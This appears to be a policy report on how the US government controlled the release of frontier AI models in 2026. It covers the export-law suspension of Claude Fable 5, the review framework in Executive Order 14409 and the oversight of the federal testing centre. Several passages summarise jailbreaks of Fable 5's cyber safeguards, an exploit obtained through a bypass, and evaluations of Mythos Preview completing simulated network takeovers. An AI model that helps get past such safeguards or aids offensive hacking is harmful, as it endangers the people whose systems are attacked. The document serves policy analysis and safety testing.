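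The institute attacked the final version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking, including how to find and exploit software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get it to finish a long one. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model, and it described these findings as interim results from a "compressed testing window".

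Anthropic published these findings in the system card on launch day. In its launch announcement, it mentioned only that the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

There is much less evidence of American testing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company worked with the US government, the UK institute and private testers before the launch, and that together they spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. Anthropic did not name the American agency. The system card has separate sections on the UK institute's tests of cyber capabilities, safeguards and alignment, but none on the US centre. The centre may well have taken part under its renegotiated agreement, but neither it nor Anthropic has published any of the centre's findings from before the launch.

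### Amazon's warning and the directive of 12 June

Amazon gave the warning that led to the directive. On Thursday 11 June, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that his researchers had got Fable 5 to provide restricted information about cyber-attacks, according to *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model, but Amazon would not discuss the details.

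Officials then held several calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argued that the weakness was narrow. Accounts differ on what happened next. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. Officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing before then about a national security threat. The calls make it hard to believe that Anthropic had no warning, but it may not have known that a legal order was coming.

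The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever that person was, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company.

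Anthropic complied that evening and published its objections. It said the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The company had seen a demonstration of the bypass, which found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry has similar narrow weaknesses, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

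Anthropic disagreed with the government over the evidence and the procedure. It did not dispute that a government should be able to stop a dangerous release, and Amodei had called for such a power in an essay a few days earlier. The company wanted a statutory process with clear rules.

Anthropic later tested its claim about other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that three less capable models had found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one flaw, a detail missing from Anthropic's first statement. All eight models Anthropic tested could do the same. These are the company's own tests, and the government has not published its evidence. Sacks, by contrast, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

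Even if Anthropic was right about the demonstration, officials had some reason to worry about what might follow. The UK institute had needed only about two days to extend its own jailbreak from single questions to multi-step tasks. A narrow weakness can lead to a broader one, and Fable 5 without its safeguards was much more capable than the models in Anthropic's comparison. This argument would have justified an urgent repair, but it is weaker grounds for a worldwide suspension with 90 minutes' notice, particularly when the UK institute's apparently broader finding had been public for three days without prompting one.

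### How export law reached people inside the United States

Under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's home country. If a firm in California shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as sending the designs to India. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. Lutnick's order therefore covered people such as a French nurse working in Seattle, as well as some of Anthropic's own researchers.

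Lutnick imposed the licence requirement through an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence for a specific export. Such letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had used them fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China. Those letters were usually confidential and aimed at particular buyers.

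The order stopped service for Americans too because Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreign nationals living in the United States. Many businesses also build Claude into their own software, so Anthropic may know which company sent a request but not which employee typed it. Since the order took effect immediately, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

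Lutnick had not formally banned Americans from using the models, so a developer that had already verified its customers' citizenship and residency status could have kept serving US citizens and permanent residents. Export control can therefore stop a release completely only while developers do not know who their users are. Greenberg Traurig was already advising businesses to review which of their foreign employees could access frontier models.

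### The disputed legal basis

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in the countries it names, such as China and Russia. The order covered every country, including close allies, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the regulation so broadly.

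It is also uncertain whether using a model over the internet is an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export bureau treated remote access to cloud software as outside its control if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export control to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

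The government could argue that access may eventually transfer some of the technology itself, because a foreign company can distil a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training a rival on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough. The regulations do not treat potential access to technology as a release. They also exempt the machine-readable form of software from the rule on deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

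Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, raised another possibility in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*: an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might count as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. This would support controls on dangerous answers, but to justify blocking all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not catch those answers, which was the point in dispute. Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible overall. It was strongest for foreign employees with access to the weights, but strict controls on their access could have shut out some of the researchers needed for the repair.

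On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Lutnick withdrew the directive a week later, while the suit was pending. By then the government had kept a frontier model off the market for more than two weeks without having to defend its authority in court.

### The negotiations and the partial return of Mythos 5

Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington on the weekend after the directive, and talks soon became daily. The government had not published any conditions for lifting the order. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick what tests were behind his decision, what the criteria were for reversing it, and who in the administration would decide. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked whether other public models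 had the same capability.

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain organisations to use it, as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The controls on Fable 5 remained. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the main concern was diversion to foreign military intelligence, because officials can check a short list of organisations more easily than hundreds of millions of anonymous users.

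Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For those few days, the government decided which customers could use a commercial model. OpenAI received a similar request that week over GPT-5.6, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

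On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. His letter listed three commitments by Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*: to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations and continued to coordinate with the government on adding others, though it no longer needed a licence to add them.

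### Who judged the repair sufficient

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier against the bypass that Amazon had reported. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic presents the classifier as its own response, developed closely with the government. It was probably also a condition of Fable 5's return, because Sacks had said that the administration first asked for a fix and hoped the model would return once Anthropic had made one.

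The US centre tested both the original safeguards and the new ones. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The centre has published no report, so the only source for this verdict is Anthropic, which benefits from it. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the verdict supports the company's original position as well as the repair, because it covers the safeguards in place when Lutnick issued the directive. However, safeguards that are very strong overall can still have a weakness that needs fixing.

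Lutnick made the final decision. He wrote on social media that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The centre belongs to his department, so its results were available to him, and they are the only technical evidence known to support his approval. How much weight he gave them is not public. He may have concluded from them that Fable 5 was safe to restore, or they may have confirmed a settlement that the two sides had already reached for political reasons.

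The directive exercised the highest level of decision power by forbidding the supply of the models to foreigners without a licence, which in practice meant any supply at all. The letter of 26 June then set conditions on who could use Mythos 5. As far as is known, the centre still contributed only information and perhaps advice, although the head of its own department had the power to forbid a release.

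Anthropic also promised the government more than its existing agreement was known to require. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it said it would give government testers earlier access to the models and their safeguards, with help from company staff. It also said it would share new safeguards for independent testing and set aside computing capacity for government research. These promises are voluntary, and Anthropic named no one outside the company to decide which models qualify.

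### Whether the case strengthens or weakens voluntary testing

On one reading, the suspension proved that the government can compel developers to act on the results of voluntary testing. Officials say they first asked Anthropic to act and used export law only when it refused. A developer that receives an unwelcome finding from government testers now knows the Commerce Department can stop its product the same evening. An administration official told Axios that any future Mythos-level model would have to go through the government before release. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the legal version of this argument, in which the cautious response to a jailbreak that might give foreigners dangerous capabilities is to suspend access first and settle the technical questions later.

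The opposite reading is that testing gives a developer no protection. Anthropic had invited two governments to attack its safeguards and published the UK institute's unfavourable findings. It still lost its newest product within hours because of a report from another company. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the directive could discourage developers from being open with the government. A company might reasonably conclude that any weakness it discloses could lead to an order.

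There was also suspicion that the order was partly a political punishment, in which case good test results could not have prevented it. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive. Officials reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. Sacks denied any link with the Pentagon dispute, and an official said that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos.

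The public record supports the second reading for the days before the directive. No one in the government is known to have weighed the earlier tests before Lutnick acted, and President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed ten days before the directive, had set up only a voluntary review. The first reading better fits what followed, because Anthropic repaired the safeguard, accepted a government retest and offered more access to its future models. But the power to compel Anthropic came from outside the testing agreements, and Lutnick could have used it against a developer that had never signed one.

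The UK institute has no comparable power behind it. In September, eWeek reported, Anthropic declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

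## The US review framework for covered frontier models and control of the testing centre

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forced Claude Fable 5 offline on 12 June 2026, the administration already had a gentler procedure on paper. Ten days earlier, in Executive Order 14409, President Trump had invited developers to show the government any models with strong hacking abilities before releasing them to selected customers. He gave the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, and only a consultative role to the Commerce Department, which houses the US centre.

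### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) covers the release of frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the Pentagon) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a review process. The Pentagon acts through the director of the NSA, and Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. The departments had to consult the National Cyber Director, who coordinates federal cyber policy from the White House, the president's assistant for science and technology, and the director of NIST. The order does not name the US centre.

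Clause (a) requires the departments to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science assistant, the director of CISA and others from the Pentagon. NIST's director is not among the officials who must be consulted, so the agency that runs the US centre has no guaranteed say in which models are covered. The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

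Only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold. A model that could help an amateur make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the framework. The government would have to rely on the centre's own agreements with developers to see such a model early.

President Biden's 2023 reporting rule used a public threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training, so a company could tell whether it was covered. A threshold based on capability is a better guide to danger, since a small, well-trained model may be better at hacking than a large one. But developers cannot apply a secret threshold to their own models.

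Under clause (b), the departments had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Developers can use it to ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. They can also work with the government to choose which partners receive the model early.

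Under the signed text, government access lasts up to 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners, with no minimum. The text does not specify how long those partners have the model before the public does, so officials may see it well over a month before public release. Press reports, including CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, often described the access as lasting up to 30 days before release, which could suggest release to the public.

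Section 2 of the order indicates that early access is meant to help defenders. Trump told agencies to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get cyber defence tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. He also ordered a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate their repair. A utility that gets a powerful model a few weeks early can look for security flaws in its own systems before attackers have the same tool.

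Under clause (c), section 3 cannot be read to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give departments, so clause (c) did not prevent Lutnick from using export law against Anthropic. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer that felt pushed into volunteering could not sue based on clause (c) alone.

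### The May draft and its 90 days

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Trump said he had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow down innovation. Press accounts of the May draft described a 90-day window, three times as long as the final one. The accounts differed on whether developers could have refused, and the signed order does not settle the matter.

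It is unclear whether the draft made review compulsory. If it did, Trump gave up a power to delay releases by as much as three months; otherwise, he only shortened the review period the government would request. A compulsory draft is plausible because news outlets had reported in early May that the administration was considering mandatory review, and clause (c) seems meant to reassure people who feared it. But officials may have dropped the compulsory element before they wrote the draft, and lawyers often add such clauses as a precaution.

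The shorter window also affects developers that are willing to take part. Thirty days is probably enough to find serious weaknesses, since the UK institute needed only a few days to make progress against Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Fixing a weakness can take longer, and Anthropic estimates that a redesign can take up to months. A 90-day window might have given a developer time to redesign a safeguard and let the testers attack it again before any partner received the model. If a developer has only 30 days, it may have to either postpone the release or go ahead with a known weakness.

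### One invented model, from first contact to release

Arden, the hypothetical developer, is training a model called Heron, which it plans to give to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. The table shows how the steps in the signed order would apply to Heron.

| Date | Step | What Arden may decline |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | Arden asks whether Heron will count as a covered frontier model | Arden may choose not to ask |
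| Mid-August | The government runs its classified benchmark, and the NSA director designates Heron | Arden may withhold the model, but has no vote on the result |
| 1 September | Government access begins, 30 days before the partners get Heron | Arden may refuse access or offer fewer days |
| September | Arden and officials choose the trusted partners | Arden may reject a name or drop the partner stage |
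| 1 October | The partners receive Heron | Arden may go ahead or wait, whatever the tests found |
| 1 November | The public receives Heron | Arden may go ahead or wait, whatever the tests found |

Arden controls every step except the designation, which has no legal effect by itself. If Arden stops cooperating after the NSA designates Heron, the order provides no penalty. The order also has no procedure for designating a model that the developer never submits.

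Suppose that on 20 September the testers find that Heron can break into a hospital network and shut down its records. They can tell Arden and urge it to wait. The order does not require anyone to approve the release, and a bad result does not extend the 30 days, so Arden could still give Heron to its partners on 1 October as planned.

The order tells Arden and the government to collaborate on the list of partners but has no rule for resolving disagreements. If officials want forty rural hospitals on the list and Arden wants forty banks that already pay for its products, either side can refuse to agree. Arden could also skip the partners and release Heron straight to the public, leaving no partner release from which to count back the 30 days.

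The framework that officials completed in August may close some of these gaps, for example by including an agreement that commits a developer to the full 30 days once it has signed. Outsiders cannot check this because the administration has not published the framework.

### A framework few people have read

Three days before the deadline, the open questions still included the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). A White House official then said the administration had finished on time. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the result as a set of cyber assessments that the government invites companies to undergo but cannot require.

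Reports differ on how much the companies knew about the framework in advance. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, which relays Axios's reporting in Croatian, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on 4 August that those three and Meta had not yet seen details of the framework, hours before officials were due to brief them. The reports could both be right if the companies commented on an early draft but had not seen the final version. In that case, the companies that agreed to the framework at the White House that day did so very soon after learning what was in it.

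Semafor expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way, which would make it a smaller change than the order suggests. It also noted that companies not included in the briefing would have to decide whether to join a scheme they had not read.

The administration planned to give the designation criteria and testing methods only to developers and researchers who needed them. An official told Axios that the government would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified, tportal reported. This suggests that at least part of the framework is unclassified and that the administration chose to keep it private.

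There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model on them, or train it to score just below the threshold. A foreign government could learn which hacking skills American officials consider most dangerous. These reasons do not apply to the procedure, because an attacker gains little from knowing how officials choose trusted partners or what happens when a developer and the NSA disagree.

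By 10 September the framework was still confidential and the White House had given no date for releasing it, CBS News reported. Neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or say whether one had taken place. The public knew that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra only because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said so. He called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework.

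A coalition of groups from the left and right made the same demand. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. These developers have particular reason to want the rules early because they cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can add a classifier after a bad test or withdraw the model. A small open-source developer might therefore need to change its plans months in advance to satisfy the review, but only its largest competitors have read the terms.

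No public version of the framework is known to have appeared since September.

### Is review mandatory in practice?

Some observers consider the framework voluntary in name only. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) describes a Senate bill that would require advanced models to be approved before release, and says it would be "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". If this is right, the United States already licenses advanced models in practice, although no statute requires it.

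The signed order, however, suggests that review is voluntary. A licensing system needs someone who can grant or refuse a licence, and section 3 gives nobody that power. Developers can decline at every stage that depends on their cooperation, and clause (c) disclaims any intention to change that. Any requirement to undergo review would therefore have to come from outside the order.

Federal purchasing could put pressure on developers to participate. The order does not make participation a condition of government contracts, but it also does not protect developers that refuse from being disadvantaged when they bid. Google DeepMind obtained a comparable protection in its 2025 memorandum with the UK government. Because the US centre also supports evaluations for federal purchasing, a company that turned down a review could meet the same evaluators when it bids for a federal contract a few months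 later.

Agencies have instructions to help hospitals, banks and utilities get access to covered frontier models where appropriate, so having a model designated could also help a developer find new customers. A developer might submit to review for this reason, without any pressure.

Export law is a much stronger form of pressure. In June, Lutnick's directive against Anthropic showed that the Commerce Department could take a model off the market within hours, regardless of section 3's language on licensing. Officials had also indicated that they expected to see future models at the level of Claude Mythos first. Executives therefore have an obvious reason to volunteer, even if nobody at the NSA threatens them.

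Meta released Muse Spark in April without an agreement with the US centre, and the only reported consequence was a series of emails pressing it to submit its models. The framework did not exist then, and Muse Spark was not known to have hacking abilities like those of Mythos. No developer is known to have openly refused a review under the framework since August, but a quiet refusal could easily have gone unnoticed because nobody has to disclose who takes part.

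The claim is therefore most convincing for a developer whose model has hacking abilities close to those of Mythos. Such a company can legally refuse, but it would take a serious commercial risk. There is little evidence that developers of less capable models face the same pressure. Even developers of the most capable models are under pressure only to let officials examine the model, which is a weaker constraint than a licensing requirement. From what is known of the framework, the government receives information, gives advice and, if the developer agrees, helps choose early customers. Any power to delay or forbid a release comes from outside the framework.

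### The NSA's two roles

The designation process has a weakness even for developers that cooperate fully. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. It argues that nobody outside the process can catch mistakes.

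The order is slightly less clear than this. Three departments develop the benchmark together, and the sentence that gives the NSA director the "determination" could refer to the threshold, individual models or both. The director must also consult other officials, but they all belong to the executive branch and the director can overrule them, so the federation's main point still holds.

Chance could easily cause a model to be wrongly designated or wrongly missed. Suppose the benchmark had 40 equally difficult challenges and a model had to solve 20 to be designated. A model with a 45 per cent chance of solving each challenge would still be designated nearly a third of the time, while one with a 55 per cent chance would be missed about one time in five. The real benchmark may be larger and better designed, but outsiders do not know how many tasks it has or what margin of error the NSA allows.

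Developers could catch some of these errors, since the government may share its assessments with them. They have a reason to challenge a designation they think is wrong, but much less reason to complain when the NSA overlooks a dangerous model, because the mistake spares them a review. An outside check would be most useful for catching the models the NSA overlooks.

The federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These are non-profit or university-run laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure buildings and experience in AI and cybersecurity, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that another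 assessor would add time and expense but considers this manageable because the laboratories already work under Pentagon contracts.

Those contracts also weaken the proposal, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon and a laboratory that depends on Pentagon funding would be checking a Pentagon agency's work. The laboratory would be independent of the companies but less independent of the officials whose errors it is supposed to find. A second team running the same tests could still catch technical faults that NSA staff had missed.

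The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. Without published criteria, a regional hospital group that officials leave off the list cannot tell whether it failed a security requirement or lacked contacts in Washington. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the benchmark and would make it harder for a developer to fill the list with its best customers.

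### A centre without a permanent director

NIST would be a natural place for such criteria, but the leadership of its testing unit was unstable by the summer. The Associated Press reported that the US centre's director lost his job in April, within days of his appointment. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would be the centre's acting director. He was still doing both jobs in early November.

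Both of Raman's posts give him a role in the review framework. Under section 3, the departments consult Commerce through him as head of NIST. He is also responsible, as acting head of the centre, for tests that may inform the framework. A separate director could have argued for the centre's position within NIST, or disagreed with NIST in front of the other agencies.

The centre's allocation of $10 million a year also leaves it little money to attract staff. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press. The company benefits from a competent tester, because a government that trusts its own evaluators may be less likely to act on a rival's warning, as the US government acted on Amazon's in June. It would be less healthy if the centre came to depend on the companies it tests to defend its budget.

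The centre largely stopped publishing its assessments during the same months, though it and the UK institute published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. Senator Budd's office took up the reported halt in June, but the Associated Press dates the questions from Congress to August. No official explanation for the halt is known, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre when the Associated Press asked in November.

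Publishing matters more for the centre than for an agency with legal powers, which can fine a company or withdraw a product even if nobody reads its reports. The centre can only persuade, and without published reports it can persuade only the company and its own superiors.

### The reported move to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. The three would report to White House science office director Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director. The report did not name them. The centre can afford only a few dozen people, so the three may be most of its senior leadership.

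A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had already invited Kratsios and Cairncross to run the centre with him about six months earlier. That would have been around April, when the centre lost its first director of the year, and about two months before the order that gave the NSA the leading role. It is unclear from the report whether the two men accepted.

It is also uncertain how far the move has gone. On 8 November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This request did not amount to a transfer, and the centre still formally belonged to the Commerce Department. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources.

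Critics fear that officials close to the president could alter or play down findings that would embarrass the AI industry. The Associated Press quotes Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, objects to the secrecy that comes with treating model safety as a national security matter. He thinks it pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

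The concern is reasonable, but the centre was not independent before. It belonged to a political department whose secretary had told it to protect American companies from foreign regulation, and it apparently stopped publishing while it was there. Moving three officials would bring them closer to the president, but the department they would leave was not neutral either. However, NIST has a long tradition of publishing technical work under its own name, which White House offices lack.

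Supporters of the change argue that it could make the centre more prominent and perhaps better funded. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. The June suspension lends this some support, since nobody is known to have considered the centre's tests of Fable 5 before Lutnick issued his directive. An evaluator working near the National Cyber Director might have had a chance to explain whether Amazon's finding was serious.

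The argument about money is weaker because Congress controls the centre's regular funding. Influence in the White House might help win a larger budget request, but it could also make the centre look partisan to the members of Congress who vote on it. Influence based on proximity is also fragile, because it depends on who holds the neighbouring offices.

### Changes after early November

Cairncross left the administration in November, and Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, was chosen to succeed him, according to Al-Ahed News' *Pentagon Official Kirsten Davies Named New US National Cyber Director*. Al-Ahed is a partisan Lebanese outlet and was relaying Axios, so its details need some caution. If the account is right, the centre's officials lost one of their two intended supervisors about a month after the plan became public.

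His departure also affects the framework, because the National Cyber Director is one of the officials the NSA must consult on designations. The NSA must also consult CISA, which has had no Senate-confirmed director since the end of the Biden administration. In November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the data company Palantir. TechCentral.ie's *Palantir CISO chosen to lead US cyber security effort* describes an agency weakened by two years of layoffs and resignations, and says the White House appears to be sidelining CISA in an important AI security initiative that the article does not name. Consultation was already a weak check on the NSA, and it is weaker when the officials being consulted are new or temporary.

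New York has started to build its own testing programme. A centre at Binghamton University will run it with the state's computing resources, and more than 80 scientists will contribute, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. The programme can study only what companies disclose publicly, whereas the federal centre has early access to unreleased models but publishes little of what it learns.

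Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills in Congress that would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organisations to check the models.

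The draft SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. It would also let the US centre limit how quickly a developer's models gain new capabilities. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency power to halt a model, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

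## Who decided the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

A developer can hold back a dangerous model without a government order, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but chose to limit its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of users. Government testers examined both models. Between these two decisions, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit a third model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

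### Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing. The company said it limited access because the model was so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme (Quartz, 2026).

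By then Anthropic had done extensive testing of its own. Its system card was 244 pages long and, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the first the company had published for a model it was not selling. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) presents the restriction as the company's own choice. There is no public evidence that an official asked for it.

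The UK institute, AISI, published its results soon afterwards in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The post appeared no later than 20 April, judging by its place in AISI's list of publications. The main test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

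The institute had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. The simulation had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

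AISI has not published when it received the model, so it is unclear whether the institute could have influenced Anthropic's decision to restrict access. If AISI had the model in March, Anthropic may have seen some results before deciding, but if AISI received it in April with the first partners, Anthropic had already decided.

The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 suggests that AISI's scores did not determine who could use a model. AISI tested GPT-5.5 a few weeks after Mythos Preview and found that it was the second model able to complete one of the institute's multi-step simulations. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics considered the two models equal on a range of cyber benchmarks. Although AISI's results for the two models were broadly similar, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available to the public and Anthropic did not do so with Mythos Preview. The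 companies may not have been equally confident in their safeguards, but that was also their own judgement.

In mid-May the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the company network attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Chance could explain the rise from three to six on the network attack, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 11 and 60 per cent. The industrial result is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed that simulation before.

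Anthropic widened access the same spring, before it launched Mythos 5 in June. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists an extension of Project Glasswing to about 150 new organisations. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic consulted the institute about the extension.

The US centre has published nothing on Mythos Preview. If it tested the model in April, the test is probably among the more than 40 evaluations that NIST counted in May without naming the models.

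### The government's request over GPT-5.6 Sol

According to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic's models went offline on 12 June, and the White House had been able to preview the model's abilities. On 24 June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The next day, news outlets reported that the administration had asked for a limited release. Altman told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model".

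WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reported that on 26 June OpenAI released the most capable version, Sol, to a "small group of trusted partners" that the administration had approved. AlgeriaTech News, a minor outlet, put the number of partners at roughly 20. OpenAI publicly objected to making such a process the long-term default. Fortune (2026) reported that the company hoped to make Sol and two smaller versions generally available within weeks, and described the government's aim as keeping the model's hacking abilities away from criminals and hostile states.

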